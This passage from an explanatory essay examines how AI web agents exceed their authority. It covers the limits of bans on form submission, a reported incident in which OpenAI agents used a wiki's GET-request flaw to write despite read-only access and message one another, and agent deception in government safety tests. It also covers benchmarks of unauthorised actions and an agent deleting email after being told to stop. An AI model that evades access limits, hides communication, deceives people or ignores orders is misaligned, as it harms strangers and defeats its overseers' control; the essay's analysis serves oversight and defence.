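| Applying for a job | The recruiter and the other applicants | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Sending a police tip | Detectives, the victim's family and anyone the tip might describe | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Voting in an online poll | Whoever relies on the result | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Making a free booking | The business and customers who wanted the slot | Allowed | Forbidden |
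| Logging in | The account's owner | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Making a purchase | The cardholder and the seller | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A tester would probably object to all of these except the search and the cookie banner, so H contains eight of the ten actions. The two-item list forbids two of the eight and leaves a gap of six. The effect-based ban clearly forbids six and probably a seventh, the poll vote, which leaves only the login. These numbers illustrate the method but aren't estimates for the web as a whole, since many of the ten actions involve forms.

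The two-item list would block somewhat more in practice than the table shows. Many employers and some booking sites require people to create an account and log in first, so a ban on logins would stop the agent there by accident. Anthropic's five-item list would block more, because its ban on entering personal data would cover the newsletter, the job application and most bookings and contact messages, provided the agent understood that the ban applied to invented details as well as real ones. The poll vote and the anonymous tip need no personal details, so only the ban on "anything destructive" might have covered them.

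Logins are a weakness of the effect-based ban. Logging in sends a password to a website but doesn't contact anyone in the ordinary sense. It may still give the agent access to private messages or saved cards, and one wrong click can then do more damage. The simplest solution is to keep the ban on logins alongside the effect-based one, since naming an action works well when whoever writes the rules knows exactly which action to prevent.

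The effect-based ban can block harmless actions, such as searching a site or answering a cookie banner, because both send information to the company that runs the site. An agent that took "send nothing to anyone" literally would stop at the first cookie banner and never read the page behind it. To avoid blocking harmless actions, the longer version allows searches and filters by name. It could also allow answers to cookie banners, for example by telling the agent to reject optional cookies.

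Narrowing "anyone" to human readers would solve the search problem but create a worse one, because many booking systems accept reservations without staff reading them. The ban would then miss a booking that takes a table from another customer. If "anyone" includes automatic systems, the ban covers the booking but arguably also the search. The phrase "anything that a person or organisation might act on" separates the two better, because the restaurant holds a table for a booking but does nothing in response to a search. Some cases are still hard to classify. A "get a price" button may calculate the price immediately or send the request to a salesperson who will call the next morning, and the agent may not be able to tell which from the page.

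Broader bans on effects have more serious problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a proposal to penalise a robot for any impact on its surroundings, and point out that moving boxes is itself an impact. They add that breaking a vase along the way could be right, for instance if the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed. A rule such as "Leave no trace on any website" would have the same faults, since even opening a page usually leaves an entry in the site's records.

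A rule like "send nothing to anyone" can also block something useful. An agent comparing rental listings might find that a site has accidentally published its tenants' passport scans, and the rule would forbid the agent from alerting the site. Little is lost in this case, because the agent can tell its user, who can then write to the site.

The effect-based ban suits research and testing, where the agent doesn't need to contact anyone, but many errands require contact. A user who wants a table for four on Friday needs the agent to send a booking request, so the instruction has to be something like "send nothing except a booking request to this restaurant". If the restaurant is full on Friday, this wording keeps the agent from booking at another restaurant, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may book a table for Saturday instead.

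## Why form submission is hard to single out

To enforce "send nothing to anyone outside this test", software around the model would need to tell which clicks send something to a person. It can check the click, the page and the request that leaves the computer, but none of these reliably shows what will happen after the request arrives.

### From the button to the server

Suppose a dentist's website has a form for requesting an appointment, with boxes, called fields, for a name, a phone number and a preferred day. The page's author gives each field a name, such as "phone", and what the visitor types becomes the field's value.

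When the visitor clicks "Request", the browser checks for missing required fields. It then triggers a submit event, which lets scripts on the page run before anything leaves the computer. A script may check the phone number, add hidden information, or cancel the normal submission and send the data another way. If no script cancels the submission, the browser puts the names and values into a request and sends it to an address that the page's author wrote into the form. The request follows HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate.

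A program on the dentist's server then processes the request. It might add a row to a database, email the receptionist or reserve the ten o'clock slot on Tuesday, and it sends back a page, perhaps a thank-you message. The side effect happens only on the server, which neither the agent nor its developer can inspect. The browser would have sent the same request even if the server discarded the data.

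### GET and POST

Every HTTP request has a method, which tells the server what kind of request it is. The two most common are GET, which asks for a page, and POST, which sends data for the server to process. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), calls GET "the primary mechanism of information retrieval".

The HTTP standard classes GET as a safe method. Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods* restates the definition that a method is safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the client (here, the browser) neither requests nor expects any change on the server. POST is not safe in this sense, and neither are PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which programs use to replace, edit and remove data.

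A program can't reliably identify form submissions by their request method. Developers often learn a simplified rule, set out by the software consultancy thoughtbot, that clicking a link sends a GET request and submitting a form sends a POST request. But an HTML form uses GET unless its author specifies POST. With GET, the browser puts the fields into the address after a question mark, so a search for "install" might lead to an address ending in "?q=install". People can then bookmark or share the results, which is why most search boxes use GET. A careful developer would choose POST for the dentist's form.

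The method is therefore a useful clue, but many POST requests are harmless. A complicated search may not fit well in a URL, so developers send it by POST even though it only retrieves information. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the IETF, the body that maintains internet standards, proposes a new method for such searches. QUERY carries data as POST does but is explicitly safe. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as RFC 10008. Harmless searches may become easier to recognise on sites that adopt it.

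Opening a page can also send requests other than GET, because the page's scripts may send data as they run. Google's crawlers, the programs that visit pages for its search index, send POST requests and occasionally PUT, PATCH and DELETE. According to http.dev, scripts on the visited pages trigger the rarer kinds. An agent that opens a page to read it would trigger the same scripts, so a filter that blocked every POST request would sometimes interrupt reading.

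The reverse error, a GET request that changes something, is more dangerous because the filter would let it through. Under the standard, a request can be safe even if the server changes something, as long as the client didn't ask for the change. For instance, most servers log every request, and a click on an advertisement may charge the advertiser. Both requests still count as safe because the visitor asked for neither effect.

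### Other signs of a submission

A program could instead look at the page and the agent's actions. The most obvious sign of a form submission is a form element, the HTML that groups fields together. But search boxes, price filters and login pages usually have one too, and many chat windows, polls and "like" buttons use a script to collect and send data without one.

Watching for clicks on a submit button works no better, because a script can make any button, image or piece of text send data. The button's wording may not make it clear that a click will submit the form. Anthropic's agents, for example, submitted government forms when they expected the click to lead to another page.

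The agent may be able to submit a form by pressing Enter instead of clicking a button. Enter runs a search in a search box, sends the message in many chat windows, and usually starts a new line in a large comment box. Anthropic's browser tool would pass on the same instruction to press Enter in all three cases. The developer's program could check which field the agent had selected, but on a page that draws its whole interface as an image, the program may have only a screenshot to check.

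Some pages save what users type without waiting for them to submit it. Shared online documents typically save each change as the user types, and some shops store an email address as soon as a visitor enters it, so that they can email people who leave without buying. Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool, also saves text as users type. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation behind Wikipedia found notes on its public Etherpad that agents, probably operated by OpenAI, had written about their tasks. A check triggered only by pressing "Submit" would have missed these notes.

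Autosaving also weakens the instruction "fill in the form, but stop before submitting it". An agent that obeys it on an ordinary form sends the company none of what it typed, but if the page saves each field as it is filled in, the company may already have somebody's name and phone number by the time the agent stops.

Combining these signs would help, because filling in a "Tell us what you saw" box and then triggering a POST request is much more suspicious than either action alone. But the combined test requires interpreting the text on the page, so it is no longer simple, and it still relies on the site using GET and POST as the standard intends.

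### Google Web Accelerator

Google Web Accelerator, a program released in 2005, fetched the pages linked from the one a user was reading so that the next click would seem faster. Links send GET requests, so fetching them early would have changed nothing on those sites if they had all followed the HTTP standard.

Many sites did not follow it. Jason (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, warned other developers on 6 May that the program was "essentially clicking every link on the page". Jason worked at 37signals, which made a web application called Backpack. Gruber (2005) recounts that the accelerator followed Backpack links such as "delete this" and "cancel that".

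Backpack's links had a safeguard, a script that asked users to confirm when they clicked. The accelerator requested each link's address directly, so the script never ran. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, notes that the program also fetched links inside password-protected applications. The login kept strangers away from the delete links, but it didn't stop the accelerator, which was working on behalf of someone who had already logged in.

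Developers disagreed about who was at fault. The standard at the time said that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. Google could argue that it had relied on the standard, but Willison pointed out that such documents define "SHOULD NOT" to allow exceptions for valid reasons. In *Google at it again*, Bicking complained that a later version made the problems worse, and argued that it was wrong to rely on a specification when common practice ignored it.

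Some developers had recognized the danger a year earlier, in a mailing list discussion of a wiki whose "revert" link undid edits through a GET request. Jan Hudec expected Google's crawler to follow the link and blamed the wiki's software. Hudec thought the fix was to require POST, and added, "I know no bot that would send POST requests." Replying in *Wiki invasions*, Bentley (2004) agreed that using GET for this broke the rules. Hudec's remark shows how a safeguard can depend on what automated programs do at the time. Today's crawlers do send POST requests, and an agent can fill in and submit a form that sends one.

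Google's program also used a rough test. *Google Web Accelerator* (Prodoehl, 2005) quotes a message from Robert Deaton explaining that in practice the program skipped encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark. The question mark was a reasonable clue, since commands to a website often follow one. But searches often do too, and the program would have skipped those needlessly. A delete link whose address ended in "/notes/12/delete" would have passed the test.

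The current standard places a stricter requirement on site owners. If an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, the owner must disable that action for GET requests. This makes the owner more clearly to blame than the old wording did, but sites that ignore the rule can still perform unsafe actions on GET requests.

### The German programming wiki

In 2026, AI agents made deliberate use of the same weakness. DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. From 24 May, agents run by OpenAI used it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents were working on timed web research tasks and left one another answers and links.

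The published counts vary. On 4 September, when the story broke, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites then known. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) gives about 13,000 edits for the week from 16 June. These figures are compatible but not independent, since all of them come from the researchers who found the activity. That group, which included Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale, reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published the data for others to check.

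The next day, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had appropriated wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company did not answer directly when Satter and Seetharaman asked how many sites were involved (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told them that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up and that OpenAI had not been in touch. Business Today (2026) reports that the cleanup took tens of hours over six weeks, with a moderator deleting pages one by one in the evenings.

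The researchers think the agents were supposed to have only read access to the internet. They wrote in their summary that the agents "found a way to use their read access to write information" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*). OpenAI has not publicly explained how, but the wiki's software offers a good explanation.

The site appears to run a version of UseMod, a wiki program whose 1.0 release dates from 2003. A person normally edits a page by typing into a form, which the browser sends in a POST request. UseMod reads the form's fields through an older piece of code called CGI.pm. As Willison explains, this code looks up a field by name and returns its value, whether it came from a POST request or the address. An agent could therefore open a long address with the page's title and new text after the question mark, and the wiki saved the edit as if someone had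 used the form.

A check based on the request's HTTP method would have classed it as reading. The agent's screen showed no form or button, and the agent sent no POST request. Willison infers that OpenAI's test environment relied on the "quite naïve" assumption that GET requests cannot update data.

PHP, a language behind a large share of older websites, has a feature like DseWiki's that mixes the two sources of data. Early versions of Django, a popular toolkit for building sites, had one too, and Django removed the last of it in 2015. Von Arx told Satter and Seetharaman that her group had credible reports of agent activity on 23 more sites. Investigators' lists included other old wikis, sites for storing text, and link shorteners run by two universities.

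If the researchers are right that OpenAI allowed its agents only to read, the edits were breaches, unlike the Philadelphia tip. Willison also believes the agents knew about the flaw and looked for wikis that had it, which would be another difference from the tip. An agent on an ordinary errand is unlikely to write an edit into a web address, but it could easily click a badly built "unsubscribe" or "cancel booking" link, as the accelerator did, and the request would look just as harmless.

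Even on a server that follows the standard, requesting a page can publish information. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Their requests contained one user's access key and queries about FBI crime data, and the university's public statistics page displayed them. Servers normally log requests, and the standard permits this, but because this log was public, an agent could post a message by requesting a page.

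### Passwords, payment cards and anonymous forms

Logins and purchases are much easier to control than form submission, because each requires something the user can withhold. A website will refuse a login without a password, and a shop will refuse an order without a card or other means of payment, whatever the model requests. The user can therefore enforce both bans without working out which click would log in or buy something.

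The protection is weaker once the agent has access. If someone lets an agent use a browser that is already logged in to a social network, the agent can post there, and a ban on logging in won't apply to the posts. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes the equivalent problem with purchases. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. Weeks earlier, the user had approved an access token, which is data that lets the application use an account. The shop accepts the order because the token is still valid and the company that provides the agent never passed on the instruction not to buy.

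Payment companies and their partners are trying to close this gap by sending the user's instructions with the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, creates records that can show which limits the user approved and what information each party received. Luitel would go further by having the agent's provider turn the request into a signed record of what the task allows, which the shop would check before accepting payment. A task with a "no purchase" limit would then fail at the checkout, even if the agent had a working token. AP2 meets only some of these requirements, and it doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

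An anonymous form has no such checkpoint, because it requires no credentials that the user could withhold from the agent. The Philadelphia police had good reason to accept anonymous tips, since some witnesses will only come forward anonymously. Requiring an account would have stopped an agent without one, but it would also have deterred some of the witnesses the police most want to hear from.

Some open forms have a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to separate people from programs. This can stop an agent, but it tests whether the visitor is human, not whether anyone authorised the message. It would also block an agent whose user had written a complaint and asked for it to be sent. The website's owner decides whether to have a CAPTCHA, so a user can't count on one to limit an agent.

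Something like AP2 could plausibly work for some forms. Luitel points out that the same difficulty arises when an agent submits a benefits appeal or requests a prescription refill. Those services generally know who their users are, so they could ask for a signed record. This seems harder for a tip line or a contact page. Most visitors are people without agents, who have no record to show, and an agent using an ordinary browser can submit the form just as they do. The site could therefore hardly require a record, though it could reject a bad one. The US standards agency NIST published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but its first effort covers agents inside organisations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources.

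### Tools with declared effects

Much of this guesswork comes from having agents operate pages designed for people. A website or program can instead offer the agent named tools, such as "search_products" or "place_order", and describe what each one does. A developer could then block "place_order" by name without interpreting clicks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, defines how a program called an MCP server offers tools to an agent's application, the client, which calls them. The server can attach labels to each tool. One marks the tool as read-only. For tools that change something, another indicates whether the change may be destructive or only adds to what is there. A third indicates whether the tool deals with an open set of outside parties, as a web search does, or a closed one, such as the agent's own notes. The defaults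 are cautious, so a tool with no labels is treated as able to change things, possibly destructive and open to the outside world.

These labels would distinguish a search from a police tip, since only the search is read-only, but they would be less useful for distinguishing the tip from a newsletter sign-up. The tip and sign-up tools both change something and deal with outsiders, and an honest server would label both as non-destructive because they only add a record. None of the labels covers whether a person will read the message and act on it.

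A label also applies to a whole tool, so if a server offers "click" as a tool, the same label has to cover clicking a menu and clicking "Submit application". Only the cautious label would be accurate, and a client that required approval for tools with that label would require it for every click.

WebMCP, a proposed web standard, would let ordinary websites describe their functions to visiting agents as named tools. The dentist's page, for example, could offer a "request_appointment" tool in place of three boxes and a button. The site's developers would write the description, and they are best placed to do so because they can look up what happens on the server. Angular, a toolkit for building websites, already has experimental support for WebMCP.

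But the site's owner may want something different from the user. *WebMCP Attack Lab* (gramli, November 2026) explores this with a mock electronics shop that has ten tools for tasks such as searching for products, managing the cart and placing orders. An agent gets a strict budget, and the shop's tool descriptions are written to persuade it to spend more. A shop that wanted more sales leads could just as easily describe "get_a_quote" as a price lookup and pass the visitor's phone number to its sales staff.

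Honest sites will get labels wrong too. A developer may correctly mark a quote tool as read-only because it only calculates a price. Six months later, a colleague adds a line that emails the sales team about every request, and nobody thinks to update the label. MCP's specification accounts for both problems by calling the labels hints and saying that clients should not base decisions on them unless they trust the server. The protocol does not check labels against what tools do, and a client would struggle to check them because the effects happen on the server.

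Labels can still be useful if the client trusts warnings more than claims that a tool is safe. A site has little to gain from falsely marking a harmless tool as one that changes data, so the client can usually believe such a warning and stop or ask the user. It should trust a read-only label much less, unless the label comes from someone the developer has reason to trust, such as a colleague who runs the server. This approach is safe but inconvenient, because on an unfamiliar site the agent would have to treat even a search tool as if it might send something.

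Labels also depend on somebody adding them. A company that wants agents to shop on its site has a reason to label it, but the volunteer who maintains a dormant wiki from the early 2000s probably never will. On sites like that, the agent has to infer from the page alone what a button is likely to do.

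## What agents do where their instructions are silent

When neither the instructions nor the page makes clear whether an agent should submit a form, the agent relies on what it learned in training. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document about how they want their models to behave, and both documents cover this situation.

### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI assumes that users will leave things out of their instructions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that an agent has to fill in the details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

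In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) requires the agent and the user to agree on a scope, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must stop and ask. In one example, a user tells the agent to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the agent reads back the dates and hotel location, proposes a budget limit of $4,000, and asks whether to go ahead. Once the scope is agreed, the agent must keep to it, even if an action outside it seems to be in the user's interest.

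Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects to a minimum, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI's examples include buying tickets, sending emails, changing outside documents "via POST requests", and making GET requests that carry a user's sensitive data. The agent should prefer methods that cause little disruption to the user or to non-users.

OpenAI also wants the agent to consider the purpose of its instructions as well as their wording, but not to use that purpose to justify starting new projects. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the agent can suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. When the user's goals are unclear, it should choose the course that risks the least irreversible harm if it has misunderstood. An agent that followed these rules would not send a tip to the police just because it found a tip form.

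On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update expands the guidance on side effects. Under the new values, a model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and consider the circumstances of the people those actions affect.

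A change to OpenAI's Model Spec arguably weakens its protection for strangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared two versions of the Spec and found that OpenAI had moved the principle of controlling side effects from root level, where users can't override it, to user level, where they can. This may make little practical difference, because users could already authorise more side effects by agreeing to a wider scope. But a user can now waive the principle on behalf of the strangers it also protects. The Spec's other rules against harm would still apply.

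Under a related root-level rule in the new version, the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. If Anthropic is right that Claude was only producing example content in Philadelphia, Claude made the mistake this rule is meant to prevent.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither a reader nor a model learns what OpenAI wants in hard cases. That is a serious drawback for anyone worried about gaps in an agent's instructions. Almost everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't invent a murder witness, but it is less obvious whether an agent comparing removal firms may ask one for a quote.

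Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules. It asks Claude to consider the standards a user would expect without stating them, and to weigh the interests of people outside the conversation. On long tasks, Claude should avoid needless stops but take special care before a potentially destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. If Claude can't do a task as specified, it should report that instead of getting round a safeguard. The advice about pausing has the same weakness as the Philadelphia test's ban on submitting anything destructive, because a model may not treat submitting a web form as destructive.

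These documents describe the developers' aims, and the models fall short of them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### How the 19.2% study defines authority

To measure how often agents exceed their authority, researchers need a definition of authority that doesn't depend on harm. Zhang and colleagues, who found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, describe each task with an "authorisation contract", (I, C, O), where I is the user's instruction, C is a set of criteria for completing the task, and O is a set of actions the user did not authorise. A run counts as out of authorisation if the agent takes at least one action in O.

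In the task about a programming error, the agent may diagnose the error and consult a forum, and it must report the correct fix. It is not authorized to post a reply through the user's account. If it reports the correct fix but also posts a reply, it succeeds at the task and exceeds its authority in the same run.

These boundaries come from 44 cases documented in news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. The researchers then changed the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to create another 242 tasks.

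A reviewing model checked that nothing the agent could see revealed the boundary, and no adapted task could include new text that named the unauthorised action or warned against it. Most of the actions in O are therefore ones the user would object to but has not forbidden, which puts them in the gap, H \ P. This makes the study a good source on what agents do when their instructions don't cover an action. But its main results don't include a comparison with the same tasks under an explicit ban, so they can't show how many of the unauthorised actions a one-sentence ban would have prevented.

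### What changes the rate

The table shows how often agents exceeded their authority under different conditions.

| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Between the four models | 15.4% | 23.7% |
| Between the three software frameworks | 18.1% | 19.7% |
| Whether the unauthorised action does direct harm | 17.9% (it does) | 20.8% (it doesn't) |
| Where the pressure comes from | 17.6% (text planted by an attacker) | 23.5% (ordinary circumstances) |
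| Whether the agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% (it did) | 21.6% (it didn't) |

The comparison of harmful and harmless actions gives little evidence that agents take more care when the stakes are high. It uses 91 pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the unauthorised action does direct harm. The difference between 17.9% and 20.8% is small enough to be due to chance, and only one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, held back clearly more often when the action was harmful. One of the study's ten harm categories is false content that reaches recipients, which would include the police tip.

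The source of pressure made a clearer difference. Agents exceeded their authority less often when an attacker's text told them to than when they met an ordinary temptation, such as a shortcut that saved several steps or an urgent item beside the one they were supposed to handle. Developers have trained their models to resist planted instructions, which may explain the difference. If so, the training did not carry over well to ordinary temptations. The study did not test the models before and after that training, so this is only one possible explanation.

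The average rates for the three frameworks are close, but the same model can behave differently in each. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Each framework has its own standing instructions and tools, and the study can't separate their effects. A developer who changes frameworks should test the agent again, even if the model stays the same.

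On average, more reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents exceeded their authority. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) points out that the direction of the change depended on the model. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority less often in all three frameworks and Claude Sonnet 5 more often. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, chance could still explain each of these changes.

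Agents usually completed the task even when they exceeded their authority. They completed 6,327 of the 6,864 runs, and 1,209 of those completed runs included an unauthorised action, which is more than nine in ten of all runs with such an action. A user who checks only whether the task is done would therefore miss most of the problems.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often, in 8.3% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 most often, in 45.6%. Agents exceeded their authority less often in runs where they consulted the user, though they still did so in 14% of those runs. The difference remained after adjusting for model, framework, effort level and task type. But asking may not be the cause, because an agent that asks may be more cautious in other ways. The user in these tests was another AI model, which replied whenever the agent contacted it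 and had orders to refuse any unauthorised proposal. Real users are often slower and less consistent.

The pressures built into the study's tasks probably raise the rate, but the researchers counted only the actions listed in O, so they missed any others the user would have objected to. None of the three frameworks was a dedicated browser agent, and each run had a limit of five minutes and 35 turns. An agent that spends an afternoon on unfamiliar websites might do better or worse.

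### Shortcuts and explicit rules

An agent may exceed its authority because it can't see another way to finish a task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) controls for this by giving the agent two ways to finish each task, a permitted one that takes more effort and an unauthorised shortcut, so the agent never needs the shortcut. The benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains, and the analysis covers 25,207 runs by 13 models. Fixed rules detect the unauthorised actions, so the count depends less on another model's reading of what the user meant.

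They also compared the unauthorised actions with the law. For every model, the provision most often at issue was the European Union's data minimisation rule, which limits organisations to the personal data they need for a purpose. An agent that opens a customer's full record to find one phone number looks at private information it doesn't need, even if this may put nobody in danger.

Coding agents do something similar when they clean up files. SmarterArticles describes *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark by Yubin Qu of Griffith University and colleagues that measures what agents do beyond the harmless requests they are given. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a cleanup and the agent deletes every file it can see, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The user had asked for some deletion but had not set a limit.

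Levy and colleagues built *ST-WebAgentBench* to test whether web agents follow explicit rules. They first released it in 2024 and later expanded it to 222 tasks, each with written policies such as getting the user's consent before certain actions. The three agents they tested completed tasks without breaking a policy less than two-thirds as often as they completed tasks overall. These agents are now old, and current ones may do much better. Still, the benchmark measures breaches, which Zhang and colleagues mostly leave out, and the results suggest that a written rule reduces the problem only as far as the agent follows it.

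### Unauthorised actions outside the benchmarks

Benchmarks usually use mock services, but agents had access to the real internet in tests disclosed in August 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. The institute ran a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). It reported that some agents had "engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations". In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a person into approving harmful code. No real-world harm resulted.

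In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker connects the results to a growing problem of control. The results can't be compared with the 19.2% rate, because one run can contain several unauthorised actions and the scenario called for aggressive behaviour from the start. OpenAI said its agents had violated rules on internet access, so by its account at least some of these actions were breaches. Comparing removal firms, for example, puts an agent under much less pressure to deceive anyone, but the tests show that agents sometimes act against strangers when they have a goal and a way to reach those people.

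METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a public catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. By mid-2026 it had 44 entries, drawn mostly from different sources than the 44 cases behind Zhang and colleagues' tasks. METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

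The catalogue can't show how common such incidents are. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff quickly reviewed more than 100 cases of cheating and picked the most interesting. Two came from companies that asked to remain anonymous. The other 24 come from public documents. Of those, 21 are from Anthropic's reports on its own models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more detail than other companies. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

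METR's definition of an incident also excludes many cases where the agent's instructions are silent. A case qualifies only if the agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, and METR describes these steps as deliberate. If Anthropic's account of the Philadelphia tip is right, the agent didn't knowingly go against anyone's wishes, so the tip might not qualify. The best-known catalogue of agents that went too far can therefore omit cases where an agent harms a stranger because it misunderstands its task.

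### Two failures with OpenClaw

In August 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, cancelled another member's place at a gym. Nobody had forbidden this, so the agent's instructions had a gap.

In the other case, the user had given the agent a clear rule. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her real email account on 23 February 2026. SmarterArticles reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway and carried on after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

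The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the model appears to have lost the rule while working through it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a task exceeds that limit, the software often replaces older text with a summary, and the model loses any instruction the summary leaves out. Zhang and colleagues include this among the 14 kinds of pressure in their study.

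When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply is weak evidence against the explanation that the rule was lost. Her question had just put the rule back into the conversation, and a model can easily produce an apology that fits what the user has told it.

Yue's instruction was stricter than a list of bans. It ruled out every action until she gave permission (default deny), so it would have covered archiving, forwarding or anything else she hadn't thought of. It failed because it existed only as text that the model could lose. The developer could have made the software repeat the rule at every turn, or block deletions until Yue approved them.

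Neither measure would have helped when the agent cancelled another person's gym booking, unless somebody had first thought of a rule against it. Repeating an instruction doesn't add anything it leaves out. A broader instruction, such as "change nothing that belongs to another person", would have covered the cancellation. A model that understood without being told that it shouldn't cancel other people's bookings would also have avoided it.

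### Whether better judgement could replace the list

Some people expect models to become so good at inferring what users want that lists of bans will be unnecessary. They have a good argument, since only something like a human assistant's common sense can cover actions nobody has foreseen.

But greater ability doesn't seem to be enough. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, how often a combination of model, effort and framework exceeded its authority had no correlation with the share of tasks it completed. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and also had the highest rate of unauthorised actions in any combination, 26.6%. A more capable agent can even go wrong in more ways, since it can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss. The models were all fairly strong, however, so the study provides little evidence about whether much better models would exceed their authority less often.

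Training aimed directly at behaviour is more promising. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They then tested the models in situations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The training therefore carried over considerably, though part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising more often that they were being tested. The study also concerned deliberate concealment, and an agent that submits a form in good faith isn't concealing anything.

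Another experiment shows how this kind of transfer can fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. After Anthropic's researchers gave it standard safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. A model may therefore give good advice about whether to contact the police and still send them a false tip while working through a list of webpages. To prevent this, developers would probably have to train it on web tasks that include harmless-looking forms whose recipients never appear on the page.

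Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has been exploring new ways to teach its models the Spec's values and will share results in future updates. Until then, the new Spec is better evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave than of how well they exercise judgement.

An agent with excellent judgement may still lack facts it needs, such as whether a "get a price" button alerts a salesperson. The user's wishes can be just as hard to work out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a performer asks the AI agent to send their show dates to a booking agent, and the AI also sends the venues, cities and ticket type. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the request, while the AI judge considered the extra details useful context. Such disagreements were rare, as the two agreed on authority in 97 of the 100 runs they both assessed. But both readings of this request were reasonable, and an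 agent can settle such a question only by asking the user.

The opposite view is that judgement will always be too unreliable to serve as the only limit. The evidence supports this for current agents. Even the best combination in the study exceeded its authority in 10.5% of runs, and Yue's agent deleted email despite a clear order. These results don't show how good models will be in five years. But a company that runs agents thousands of times could not depend on judgement alone unless agents exceeded their authority at an extremely low rate.

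Outside enforcement avoids this problem for actions that software can recognise, but submitting an anonymous form is rarely one of them. If a developer lets an agent use such forms, either the agent or a person still has to judge what each form will do before the agent submits it.

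## Allowing only named sites and actions

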